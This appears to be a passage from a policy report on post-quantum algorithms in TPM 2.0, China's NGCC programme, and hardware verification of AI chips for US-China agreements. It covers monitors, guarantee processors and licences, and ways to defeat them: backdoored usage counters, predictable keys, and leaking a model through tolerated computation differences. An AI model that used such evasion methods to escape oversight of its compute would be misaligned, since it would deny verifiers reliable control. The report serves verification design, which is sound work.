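No known quantum computer is large enough to break keys used in practice. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so encryption keys need replacing before such a machine exists. Signatures are less urgent because a forged quote is useful only if a verifier still accepts the broken algorithm. Even so, manufacturers have to plan for the end of a TPM's service life, which may be many years away.

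### Larger keys in a small chip

NIST published two main replacements in August 2024. ML-DSA produces signatures, and ML-KEM lets a sender use a public key to create a random secret and a ciphertext from which only the private key's holder can recover that secret. The security of both relies on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small errors.

They also avoid one cause of distrust between states. Each key pair has its own large table of public numbers, generated from a fresh random seed, so the designer does not have to explain the origin of a single shared curve. A state might still worry that a rival knows of a better attack on the underlying problem.

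The main drawback is size. These are the figures in bytes:

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature or ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 signature (ECDSA) | 64 | 64 |
| SM2 signature | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| P-256 key exchange | 64 | 64 |
| SM2 encryption of a 32-byte secret | 64 | 128 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
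| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 |

Private keys are less of a problem, because a chip can store a seed of 32 or 64 bytes and regenerate the rest.

A quote and its signature take 217 bytes with either P-256 or SM2. With ML-DSA-44 the total would grow to about 2,570 bytes, and with ML-DSA-87 to nearly 4,800. The TCG's earlier sample code limited a whole command or reply to 4,096 bytes, so the ML-DSA-87 version would not fit.

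Working memory is also tight. ML-DSA's table has 16 to 56 polynomials, depending on the version, each with 256 coefficients. At four bytes per coefficient, the smallest table takes 16,384 bytes, about 21 times as much as a PCR bank. A chip can generate the table in pieces to save memory, but this slows signing.

### New TPM commands in 2026

Version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library, which the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) announced on 22 March 2026, is the first to support ML-DSA and ML-KEM. According to the TCG's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), endorsement keys can use ML-KEM and attestation keys can use ML-DSA. The implementer's guide in wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* lists three new algorithm identifiers and eight new commands.

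ML-DSA needs new commands because the existing ones have the TPM sign a short digest. In its standard form, ML-DSA signs the whole message after combining it with a hash of the public key, much as SM2 uses its identity value Z. A caller now starts a signing sequence with a particular key, sends the message in pieces and then requests the signature.

This arrangement also avoids the problem that led the TCG to leave Z out of SM2 quotes. The chip itself adds the hash of the public key and receives the message from its first byte, so it can still check whether an outsider is trying to imitate the marker at the start of a genuine quote.

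ML-KEM needs its own pair of commands, `TPM2_Encapsulate` and `TPM2_Decapsulate`, both listed in wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release*. RSA lets a sender choose a secret and encrypt it, whereas ML-KEM produces the secret itself. To send particular data with ML-KEM, the sender has to encrypt the data with that secret in a separate step.

The connection between the chip and the computer also had to change. Version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* allows larger transfers through the command response buffer, an area of memory that the chip and computer use to exchange messages.

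The TCG had designed the existing signature commands for algorithms that take a digest and return a small signature, so SM2 fit them but ML-DSA did not. The registry could assign identifiers to both, but algorithms were interchangeable only if they had similar inputs and outputs.

The TCG calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it meets version 1.07 of the PC profile, and "PQC-upgradable" if a secure update in the field can bring it to that level. The update process must itself resist quantum attacks, because otherwise an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the signature on an update and replace the firmware. The TCG had already given registry numbers in 2023 to LMS and XMSS, two hash-based signature schemes that suit firmware updates.

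One of the first implementations is wolfSSL's firmware TPM, which runs on ordinary embedded processors rather than a dedicated security chip. Its developers test it against NIST's known answers and with random input. Buyers of dedicated chips had less evidence to judge them by. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group was still updating its certification programme, so no manufacturer could yet obtain TCG certification for a PQC-ready TPM.

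### China's selection programme

China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms through the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC). The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS), which runs it, set out the timetable in ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026):

- **5 February 2025:** ICCS launched the programme and asked for comments on draft requirements.
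- **9 October 2025:** it opened submissions for public-key algorithms and hash functions.
- **30 April 2026:** new submissions closed.
- **30 June 2026:** the period for updating existing submissions ended.

ICCS then planned to check the submissions, announce the candidates for the first round and publish a status report after each round. It also intends to invite block ciphers, which would give China a chance to replace SM4 with a cipher with a longer key. It has not fixed the number of winners and reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms.

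The NGCC process is much more open than the one that produced SM2. ICCS invited proposals from around the world, and Wang (2025) forwarded the announcement to NIST's post-quantum mailing list within days. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported on 30 November 2026 that Chinese and foreign experts had just reviewed NGCC publicly at an international conference for the first time. Dustin Moody, a NIST mathematician, spoke at the conference in Nanjing.

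Xinhua described the programme as still under way and named no candidates. National standards are probably some years off. An expert quoted in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum cryptography in 3 years* (Chen, 2026) predicted in March 2026 that China would have the standards within three years.

Some Chinese institutions have started preparing anyway. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that researchers had tested post-quantum cryptography for mobile banking, online banking and interbank transfers in realistic simulations at several major Chinese banks. The project also produced China's first industry guide to managing the transition in banking. The guide is a group standard, issued by an association rather than the government, but its sponsors want it to become a national standard.

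Moody was not surprised that China wanted its own algorithms. In The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*, he attributes the decision to China's long-standing distrust of American cryptography standards. He does not rule out NIST adopting a Chinese algorithm if it were enough of an improvement.

China also has a technical reason to seek alternatives. ML-DSA and ML-KEM rely on related mathematical problems, so one discovery could weaken both. ICCS lists novelty and diversity among its aims. On 4 December 2026, Chinese state television reported that an American AI company's unreleased model had found a new algorithm that might break some post-quantum cryptography, according to 格隆汇's *央视谈AI破解“抗量子密码”* (2026). The broadcaster said existing systems were still secure but called for early planning.

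### Room for both sets in one registry

The TCG's registry has room for both the American and Chinese algorithms. It has 32,768 identifiers, from 0 to 0x7FFF, and the TCG excludes only six of them to avoid confusion with TPM 1.2. Manufacturers could also add Chinese algorithms without losing PQC-ready status, because the PC profile allows extra algorithms.

Whether the TPM 2.0 commands could support China's post-quantum algorithms depends on which ones China chooses. A signature scheme similar to ML-DSA could probably use the new signing sequence with little change. A multivariate scheme, which relies on systems of quadratic equations, might not fit because its public keys can be very large. UOV, a well-known example, has signatures of about 100 bytes, but its public keys are over 40,000 bytes even when compressed. One of the talks on NGCC in Nanjing was about multivariate signatures, so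 China might choose such a scheme.

Timing is a more immediate problem. The TCG took 19 months to add ML-DSA and ML-KEM after NIST published them. If China finishes its standards in early 2029 and the TCG takes equally long, the library will not include the Chinese algorithms until late 2030. The ISO/IEC edition now on ballot cannot include algorithms that China has not yet selected. The only post-quantum algorithms in the common specification are therefore likely to be NIST-standardised ones for several years.

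The new algorithms may also need replacing sooner than expected. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to their findings and added safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. AI systems that can find weaknesses in cryptography are a good reason to make the algorithms on chips replaceable.

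Two states that don't fully trust any one algorithm could require two signatures, each made with a different algorithm. Barker and colleagues describe hybrid signatures, which usually combine an established algorithm with a post-quantum one, and note that some standards bodies are considering hybrids of two post-quantum algorithms. A TPM could get much the same result by quoting the same registers and nonce twice, once with an American algorithm and once with a Chinese one. If the verifier required both signatures, an attacker would have to break both algorithms to forge a report.

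This would more than double the data in some cases and require two sets of certificates, and both states would still rely on the same chip.

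## Applying the TPM 2.0 design to AI accelerators

A common accelerator specification could copy much of TPM 2.0's structure, including its commands, algorithm numbers and profiles, but American and Chinese verifiers would still depend on whoever designed the chip.

This dependence mattered less for TPMs because each country could buy them from suppliers it trusted and use them mainly to protect its own computers. Under an AI agreement, each country would rely on reports from chips in the other's data centres, whose operators might want those reports to be false.

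### What a common specification would cover

Early proposals built on security features that companies already sold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in January 2024 that leading AI chips already had much of the required functionality. CNAS (2024) gave the TPM as one example, noting that some multiplayer games use it to prevent cheating. The parallel with AI chips is close because the game company is checking a computer whose owner may be trying to deceive it.

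The research organisation RAND published designs for restricting chips the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises them and rates how close 20 such mechanisms are to use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general device, the FlexHEG. It puts an accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which monitors the data going in and out, signs claims about it and can also enforce rules.

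Together, these proposals suggest that a common specification would need to cover the following functions:

| Function | Closest TPM feature | Readiness, based on Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, firmware measurement and signed reports | Endorsement key, PCRs and quotes | Near-term using existing features, but resisting a state needs more research |
| Location | None | Near-term if software measures signal delays |
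| Connections to other chips | None | Speculative if the chip itself limits them |
| Usage records | None | Needs research and development |
| Licences that limit operation | None | Needs research and development |

Nvidia already has working versions of the functions in the first row. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, a chain of five certificates connects Nvidia's root certificate to the key that signs a GPU's reports. The GPU derives that key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, a method the newest TPM specification also allows. A common standard could also build on SPDM and TDISP, existing protocols for authenticating a device and connecting it securely to a virtual machine.

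Location reports could help chip owners show that they have not passed chips on to banned buyers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

`distance ≤ (round-trip time / 2) × 200 km per millisecond`

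A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The standard would also have to specify who runs them, and each state would presumably want some of its own.

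An accelerator could report which chips it has exchanged data with, so that a verifier could estimate the size of the cluster. RAND's 2024 report went further and proposed chips that can communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. That restriction may become less useful over time because, as Ansari notes, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

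Usage records need an agreed unit. Accelerators can do the same multiplication at several levels of precision, and low-precision operations need less hardware. Unless the standard specified how to count operations at each precision, two correctly working chips could report different totals for the same training run. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against an adversary, because they are debugging tools that firmware can access.

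A licence is a signed message that lets a chip keep working for a limited time or number of operations. Under RAND's offline licensing scheme, a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Unlike a TPM's reports, licensing would let the issuer shut down someone else's data centre.

Only some treaty proposals depend on these functions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four included on-chip verification and three included firmware-based licensing, while seven included on-site inspectors.

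### How much of the TPM pattern transfers

None of these proposals appears to discuss the TPM and TCM as a precedent for a standard that rivals could share. CNAS mentioned the TPM again in December 2024, but only as an existing product. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists TPM processors as possible components of a FlexHEG. The comparison below is therefore this report's own inference from the history of TPM 2.0.

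| Part of TPM 2.0 | Does it transfer to accelerators? |
|---|---|
| Common command set | Yes for identity, firmware and signed reports, but the other functions need new commands |
| Registered algorithms | Yes, unless designers build the algorithms into fixed circuits |
| National profiles | For cryptography, but both countries would have to require the same verification functions |
| National certification | Only for chips that a country uses itself |

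The command set should be the easiest part to reuse. Creating a key or signing a quote works the same way in a laptop and a data centre, and software companies would gain from writing one program for both Nvidia's and Huawei's accelerators. Usage records and licences are harder to standardise, because TPM 2.0 mostly covered functions that PC makers had already shipped in TPM 1.2, whereas nobody has yet deployed a tamper-resistant usage meter for AI chips.

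Algorithm numbers are useful only if the chip can run more than one algorithm. One design for off-switches, which Ansari describes, spreads 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block has its own ECDSA circuit for checking licences and a public key in permanent memory. At 40,000 transistors per block, the total is modest:

`10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors`

That is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Adding SM2 circuits might double the share, which a manufacturer could probably accept. But nobody could replace either algorithm after manufacture, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. Fixing the algorithms would repeat the mistake of TPM 1.2, and the chip that contains them costs tens of thousands of dollars.

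China already has something like a profile for accelerators. CSAC's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) is a voluntary standard from the Cyber Security Association of China, which Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba Cloud and others helped draft. It separates requirements from recommendations:

- **Required:** a unique identifier, checks on firmware updates, protection against returning to old firmware, and secure storage for keys.
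- **Recommended:** an identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust, firmware checks at start-up, and a protected environment for models and data.

The standard has no functions for location, usage records or licences. It recommends but does not require an identity certificate, so a chip could comply without being able to prove its identity cryptographically. In January 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a guide to the same seven areas of chip security, with basic and enhanced levels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide* (2026).

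TPM profiles could differ because each served its own market. Under an AI agreement, each country's profile would have to require the functions that the other country's verifiers relied on. Otherwise a chip could conform to the standard but lack the features needed to check it, and Germany's objection to TPM 2.0 would apply more strongly.

Certification has a similar problem. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the State Cryptography Administration's testing centre to meet CSAC's standard. That certificate may satisfy a Chinese buyer, but it gives the United States little reason to believe reports from a Chinese data centre. France's evaluation of NationZ's TPM is a better model, because a foreign laboratory examined a Chinese chip with its maker's cooperation.

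### One accelerator and two verifiers

Suppose the American and Chinese governments have agreed to limit AI training. An American company designs an accelerator with both cryptographic suites, and a data centre in a third country runs it. Each government wants to know which firmware the chip ran in June and how many operations it performed.

The chip has two signing keys. The designer certifies a P-256 key under its own root. A Chinese authority certifies an SM2 key under a separate root, after its staff have watched the factory register the chip. Each verifier sends its own nonce, and the chip signs two records:

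`American record = ID || SHA256(F) || 10^21 operations || nonce_US`

`Chinese record = ID || SM3(F) || 10^21 operations || nonce_CN`

ID is the chip's serial number and F is its firmware. The American record has an ECDSA signature, and the Chinese record has an SM2 signature.

| Question | What each verifier can establish |
|---|---|
| Did a registered chip sign the record? | Yes, if the private key is secret and the certificate is honest |
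| Is the record new? | Yes, because it contains the verifier's nonce |
| Did the chip report approved firmware? | Yes, if the verifier has a list of approved digests made with its own hash function |
| Did the same chip sign both records? | Only if the certificates link the two keys |
| Did the chip really perform 10^21 operations? | No, the signature shows only that the chip reported that number |

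Forging both records would require breaking both suites. The separate roots also prevent the American company from certifying a nonexistent chip to the Chinese verifier by itself.

Now suppose the designer is dishonest and has added a hidden instruction that makes the usage counter skip every second operation. The chip performs 2 × 10^21 operations and reports 10^21. Both signatures are valid, and both firmware digests are on the approved lists. The two records also agree, but both take the count from the same counter, so their agreement is not evidence that the count is correct.

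The designer could also make the chip calculate both private keys from its serial number and a secret the designer kept. The public keys would look random, and the Chinese authority would certify the SM2 key in good faith. The designer could then sign any record under either suite without having the chip. An American verifier would face the same risks with an accelerator designed in China.

### What a choice of algorithms leaves unsolved

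**Design and manufacture.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers a verifier that trusts neither the chip's designer nor the factory. This is harder than the case security researchers often assume, in which the factory might be dishonest but the designer is not. The verifier has to check both that the chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor.

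No single check is enough against a highly capable adversary, according to an April 2026 study by Ilhan and colleagues, as summarised in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). An attacker could hide a flaw in a circuit the chip's designer bought from another company, alter the impurities in the silicon, or put a different piece of silicon in the package. A software update could not repair any of these.

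The chip's designer normally signs firmware updates, and its government might force it to sign a version that misreports usage. Requiring signatures from both governments would prevent that, but either government could then block an urgent security fix. The risk is greater in one version of the FlexHEG, in which the guarantee processor stops the accelerator unless it receives an update about every three months. A government could then shut down its rival's data centres by withholding its signature.

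Verifiers also need a trustworthy list of firmware digests. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce it together by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment.

Separate root keys stop either side from certifying chips for both, but they don't protect the secrets inside each chip. A dishonest manufacturer could copy those secrets or make them predictable, as with a TPM. Baker and colleagues recommend a way to revoke stolen keys, but that helps only after somebody notices the theft.

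**Physical tampering.** An operator may have the chips in its own building for years. If it extracts a chip's private key, another device can impersonate that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security problem for location reports.

Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts four products on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical protection, but engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to the shape and heat of an accelerator. Replacing accelerators that turned out to be insecure would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate a cost of $120 billion for four million H100s.

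### Open designs and joint inspection

Publishing the complete design of a leading accelerator would reveal its maker's most valuable trade secrets. The FlexHEG proposals call for publishing only the design of the guarantee processor, which could be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator. Experts in both countries could then search it for backdoors, much as cryptographers have examined SM2 and SM3.

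Some states might not accept a rival's design even after such a review. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Dual_EC_DRBG as an example of why. They suggest that rival states could design the sensitive parts together from the start and justify every choice to each other. This would be slower than adapting an existing product but would make a backdoor harder to hide.

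An open design still leaves the question of what the factory actually made. Aarne and Petrie propose several kinds of joint oversight:

- Representatives of each bloc watch production in person and on camera.
- A separate organisation tests every guarantee processor.
- Customers receive randomly chosen devices, so nobody can send a bad batch to a particular buyer.
- Inspectors take about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed tests, and compare images of its circuits with the published design.

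If a factory makes n bad chips and inspectors sample a fraction p of its output, the chance that their sample includes at least one bad chip is:

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

| Bad chips | Sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling is suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs, because breaking the limit would take thousands of chips. It is much weaker against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

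The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they miss half, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 percent. Sampling also cannot reveal a backdoor in the approved design, because every chip would contain it and so match the design.

Detailed imaging can involve removing a chip's layers one at a time, which destroys it. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, sampling 1,000 this way from a production run of one million would cost $30 million. A separate guarantee processor would be much cheaper to sample, which is another reason to keep security functions out of the main chip.

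### Two independent roots of trust

A machine can also contain two security components from different makers. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that combines an AMD server processor with a TPM. One of the researchers, Qin Yu, helped draft China's TCM standards.

In CCxTrust, the AMD processor measures the lower layers of the system and the start of each virtual machine. The TPM measures the host's software and the programs that run later. Both sets of measurements go into one report, which makes it harder for an attacker to combine genuine parts from different machines. The owner also runs a certificate authority that registers each server, so routine checks no longer go through AMD's certificate chain. The team reports a 24 percent gain in attestation efficiency, although its protected TPM was about 16 percent slower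 than an ordinary one.

This makes the owner less dependent on AMD's certificates, but the owner must still trust AMD's silicon. The security analysis assumes that both the processor hardware and the TPM are trustworthy. The two also split the measurements, so the TPM could not reveal every false measurement from the processor.

Aarne and Petrie propose a stricter design in which each bloc makes a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors sit in one device and check the same data, and the device locks if their outputs differ. This design is the closest counterpart to TPM 2.0 because the two sides would share a specification but make their own chips. The processors would have to compare records before signing them, because an ECDSA signature and an SM2 signature never match. Each could then sign the agreed record with its own country's algorithms.

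A dishonest processor could not issue a false report alone, but it could disagree on purpose and shut down the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote. That would work well among three independent parties, but with only two blocs, whichever controlled two of the processors would decide the vote.

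The circuit that compares the processors also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one made by each bloc. They say buyers might tolerate, for example, security costs rising from 5 to 10 percent of the accelerator's price.

The processors would still need an independent way to check what the accelerator was doing. If both only read its usage counter, their readings would match even if the count was false. They could do better by measuring all the data that enters and leaves the accelerator and repeating a small share of its calculations.

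### Monitoring devices outside the chip

Separate monitors avoid some of these problems because neither the accelerator's designer nor its factory has to make them. Two of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe use such monitors. One uses network taps to record data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors such as power meters. Some versions of these monitors could work with accelerators already in use.

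Cankaya and colleagues propose a monitor for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The device cleans the traffic by overwriting unused fields and sending data on a fixed schedule, which removes many ways to hide a message.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes, and the operator has to repeat the matching calculations in a secure facility.

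Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computing anything, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither controls the result.

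The verifier needs relatively few checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

The most serious weakness is that AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result twice. If the verifier tolerates small differences, an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second in the worst case:

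`200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits per token = 40 million bits per second`

That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and some AI developers have already published software that does so.

The monitor also has to be the data centre's only connection to the outside, so someone must inspect the site for hidden cables and radio links. A tap at the boundary would not directly reveal a secret calculation whose results stayed inside. The device still needs testing in hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps by default and does not require chips that both sides trust.

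TPM 2.0's approach to algorithms would work well for these monitors. An American-made tap could hash the traffic with SHA-256 while a Chinese-made tap hashed the same traffic with SM3, and both could use one record format. These records would come from devices with different designers, unlike two reports from the same accelerator, so a mismatch could expose a tap that produces false records.

Monitors on known data centres cannot find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to become unmanageable as the amount of computing needed to break an agreement falls, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. However, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would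 be enough for some agreements, while others would require major investment.

External devices could also arrive sooner than new accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a secure processor and enclosure for reporting location would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. CNAS, cited by Ansari, estimated in 2024 that functions built into the accelerator would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A shared standard could therefore start with the external devices, and chip designers could add compatible functions to later accelerators.

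## Whether the United States and China would accept such a standard

China and the United States could both accept TPM 2.0 because neither had to reveal anything to the other. A governance feature in an accelerator is useful only if it gives an outsider information about its owner or power over that owner, so each government would want something in return. The American measures now close to becoming law offer China nothing in return, and China's internet regulator has treated the idea behind them as a security threat. The two governments are therefore more likely to share a specification as part of a wider agreement on AI than as an extension of American export controls.

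### What each state would gain and reveal

A company that uses a TPM decides who receives the quotes, and it usually benefits if a quote shows a problem. With a governance feature, the owner pays for the hardware but a rival receives the report, and some features would also let that rival restrict the chip.

| Feature | What the verifying state gains | What the other state reveals | What a state could block |
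|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A count of registered chips | The size of its stock, including any smuggled chips | Registration of new chips |
| Location | Evidence that chips are still at declared sites | A map of its data centres | Checks by the other side's servers |
| Usage records | Evidence of large training runs | How much computing its developers use, and when | Agreement on how to count operations |
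| Licences | The ability to stop a chip | How far its industry depends on that chip | The other side's use of its own data centres |

American developers have more computing power than Chinese ones, so they would have more to disclose if both sides reported everything. But much of the AI work in China runs on American-designed chips, while few Chinese accelerators are used in the United States. If only American designs had these features, the United States would learn about Chinese data centres while China would learn almost nothing about American ones.

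A common specification would be more useful to the United States if it also covered Huawei's accelerators, because American export licences provide little information about chips that China makes for itself. China would mainly gain reports from American data centres and perhaps more dependable access to imported chips.

Both governments would probably want to exclude military and intelligence sites, since a list of chip locations could be used to choose targets. But an excluded site would be an obvious place to hide a prohibited training run, so the agreement would have to limit how many chips could go there.

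A state that dislikes a new version of TPM 2.0 can keep using the old one. Under an AI agreement, it would want a say in firmware changes, new kinds of report and who may act as a verifier. A veto over each of these would protect it from one-sided changes, but its rival would hold the same vetoes and could use any of them to paralyse the system.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, chip verification has advanced mainly as a way to catch smugglers. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. According to its official title, the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to "issue standards" for security mechanisms in chips. These standards would be American regulations for exporters and would not go to an international ballot.

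The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, listed mechanisms that could qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or a subsidiary, that it still controls the chips and can account for them all
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
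- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

An exporter could therefore comply without adding anything to the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably detect illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are already feasible. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits need only be "periodic", so an operator with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits at random or at short notice. The criticism is sound, although the Commerce Department could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

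The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that implementing the bill would occupy ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. At an average of $240,000 each per year, they would cost about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Besides any checking, those ten people would write the regulations, process licences and report to Congress on whether the mechanisms work. This suggests that exporters, their customers or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

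The bill has had broad support. The committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act* page. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article reproduced by Sen. Jim Banks's office, said that senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes.

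House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defense bill, and only the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was still missing (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Scott signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 4 December the Act was close to passing but not yet law, and the leaders expected to release the final text within days.

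The bill's supporters want it in order to compete with China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, justified the bill by describing "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports without losing track of the chips, which would keep other countries from buying Chinese alternatives. A draft in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* states that American technology should be the foundation of the global AI ecosystem. None of these arguments gives China a reason to adopt the same mechanism.

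### China's response over the H20

China reacted before any committee had approved the bill. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The United States had agreed about two weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume.

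In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. The White House had given the regulator another reason for suspicion eight days before the summons, when its AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

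Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply in English and Chinese, arguing that permanent kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that let the government decrypt users' messages. Researchers found security flaws in that chip. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

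In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

Like the TPM ban that affected HP and Dell in 2006, these restrictions combine a plausible security concern with help for Chinese suppliers. Foreign accelerators are harder for China to replace than TPMs were, which may explain why it has made exceptions. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner.

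The United States had just attached conditions to such sales. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) that January capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers received. Chinese buyers had to screen their remote users, and applicants had to give the US government a list of remote users in China and several other countries. Before export, an outside laboratory had to check what the chips in every shipment could do.

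China's approval is weak evidence that it would tolerate some disclosure to the United States when it needs the chips. The companies allowed to buy may not have met every American condition, and according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences by December 2026. The laboratory check could add to Chinese suspicions, because it gives someone chosen by the exporter access to each shipment before it leaves the United States.

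China's Data Security Law is another obstacle. Article 36 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese operator might therefore need its government's permission to send usage or location records to the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has since built much of what it seemed to resist. In December 2025 it offered location verification as optional software for customers who wanted to monitor their own accelerators. By November 2026 it was requiring some customers to use the software in order to do business with it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

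On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

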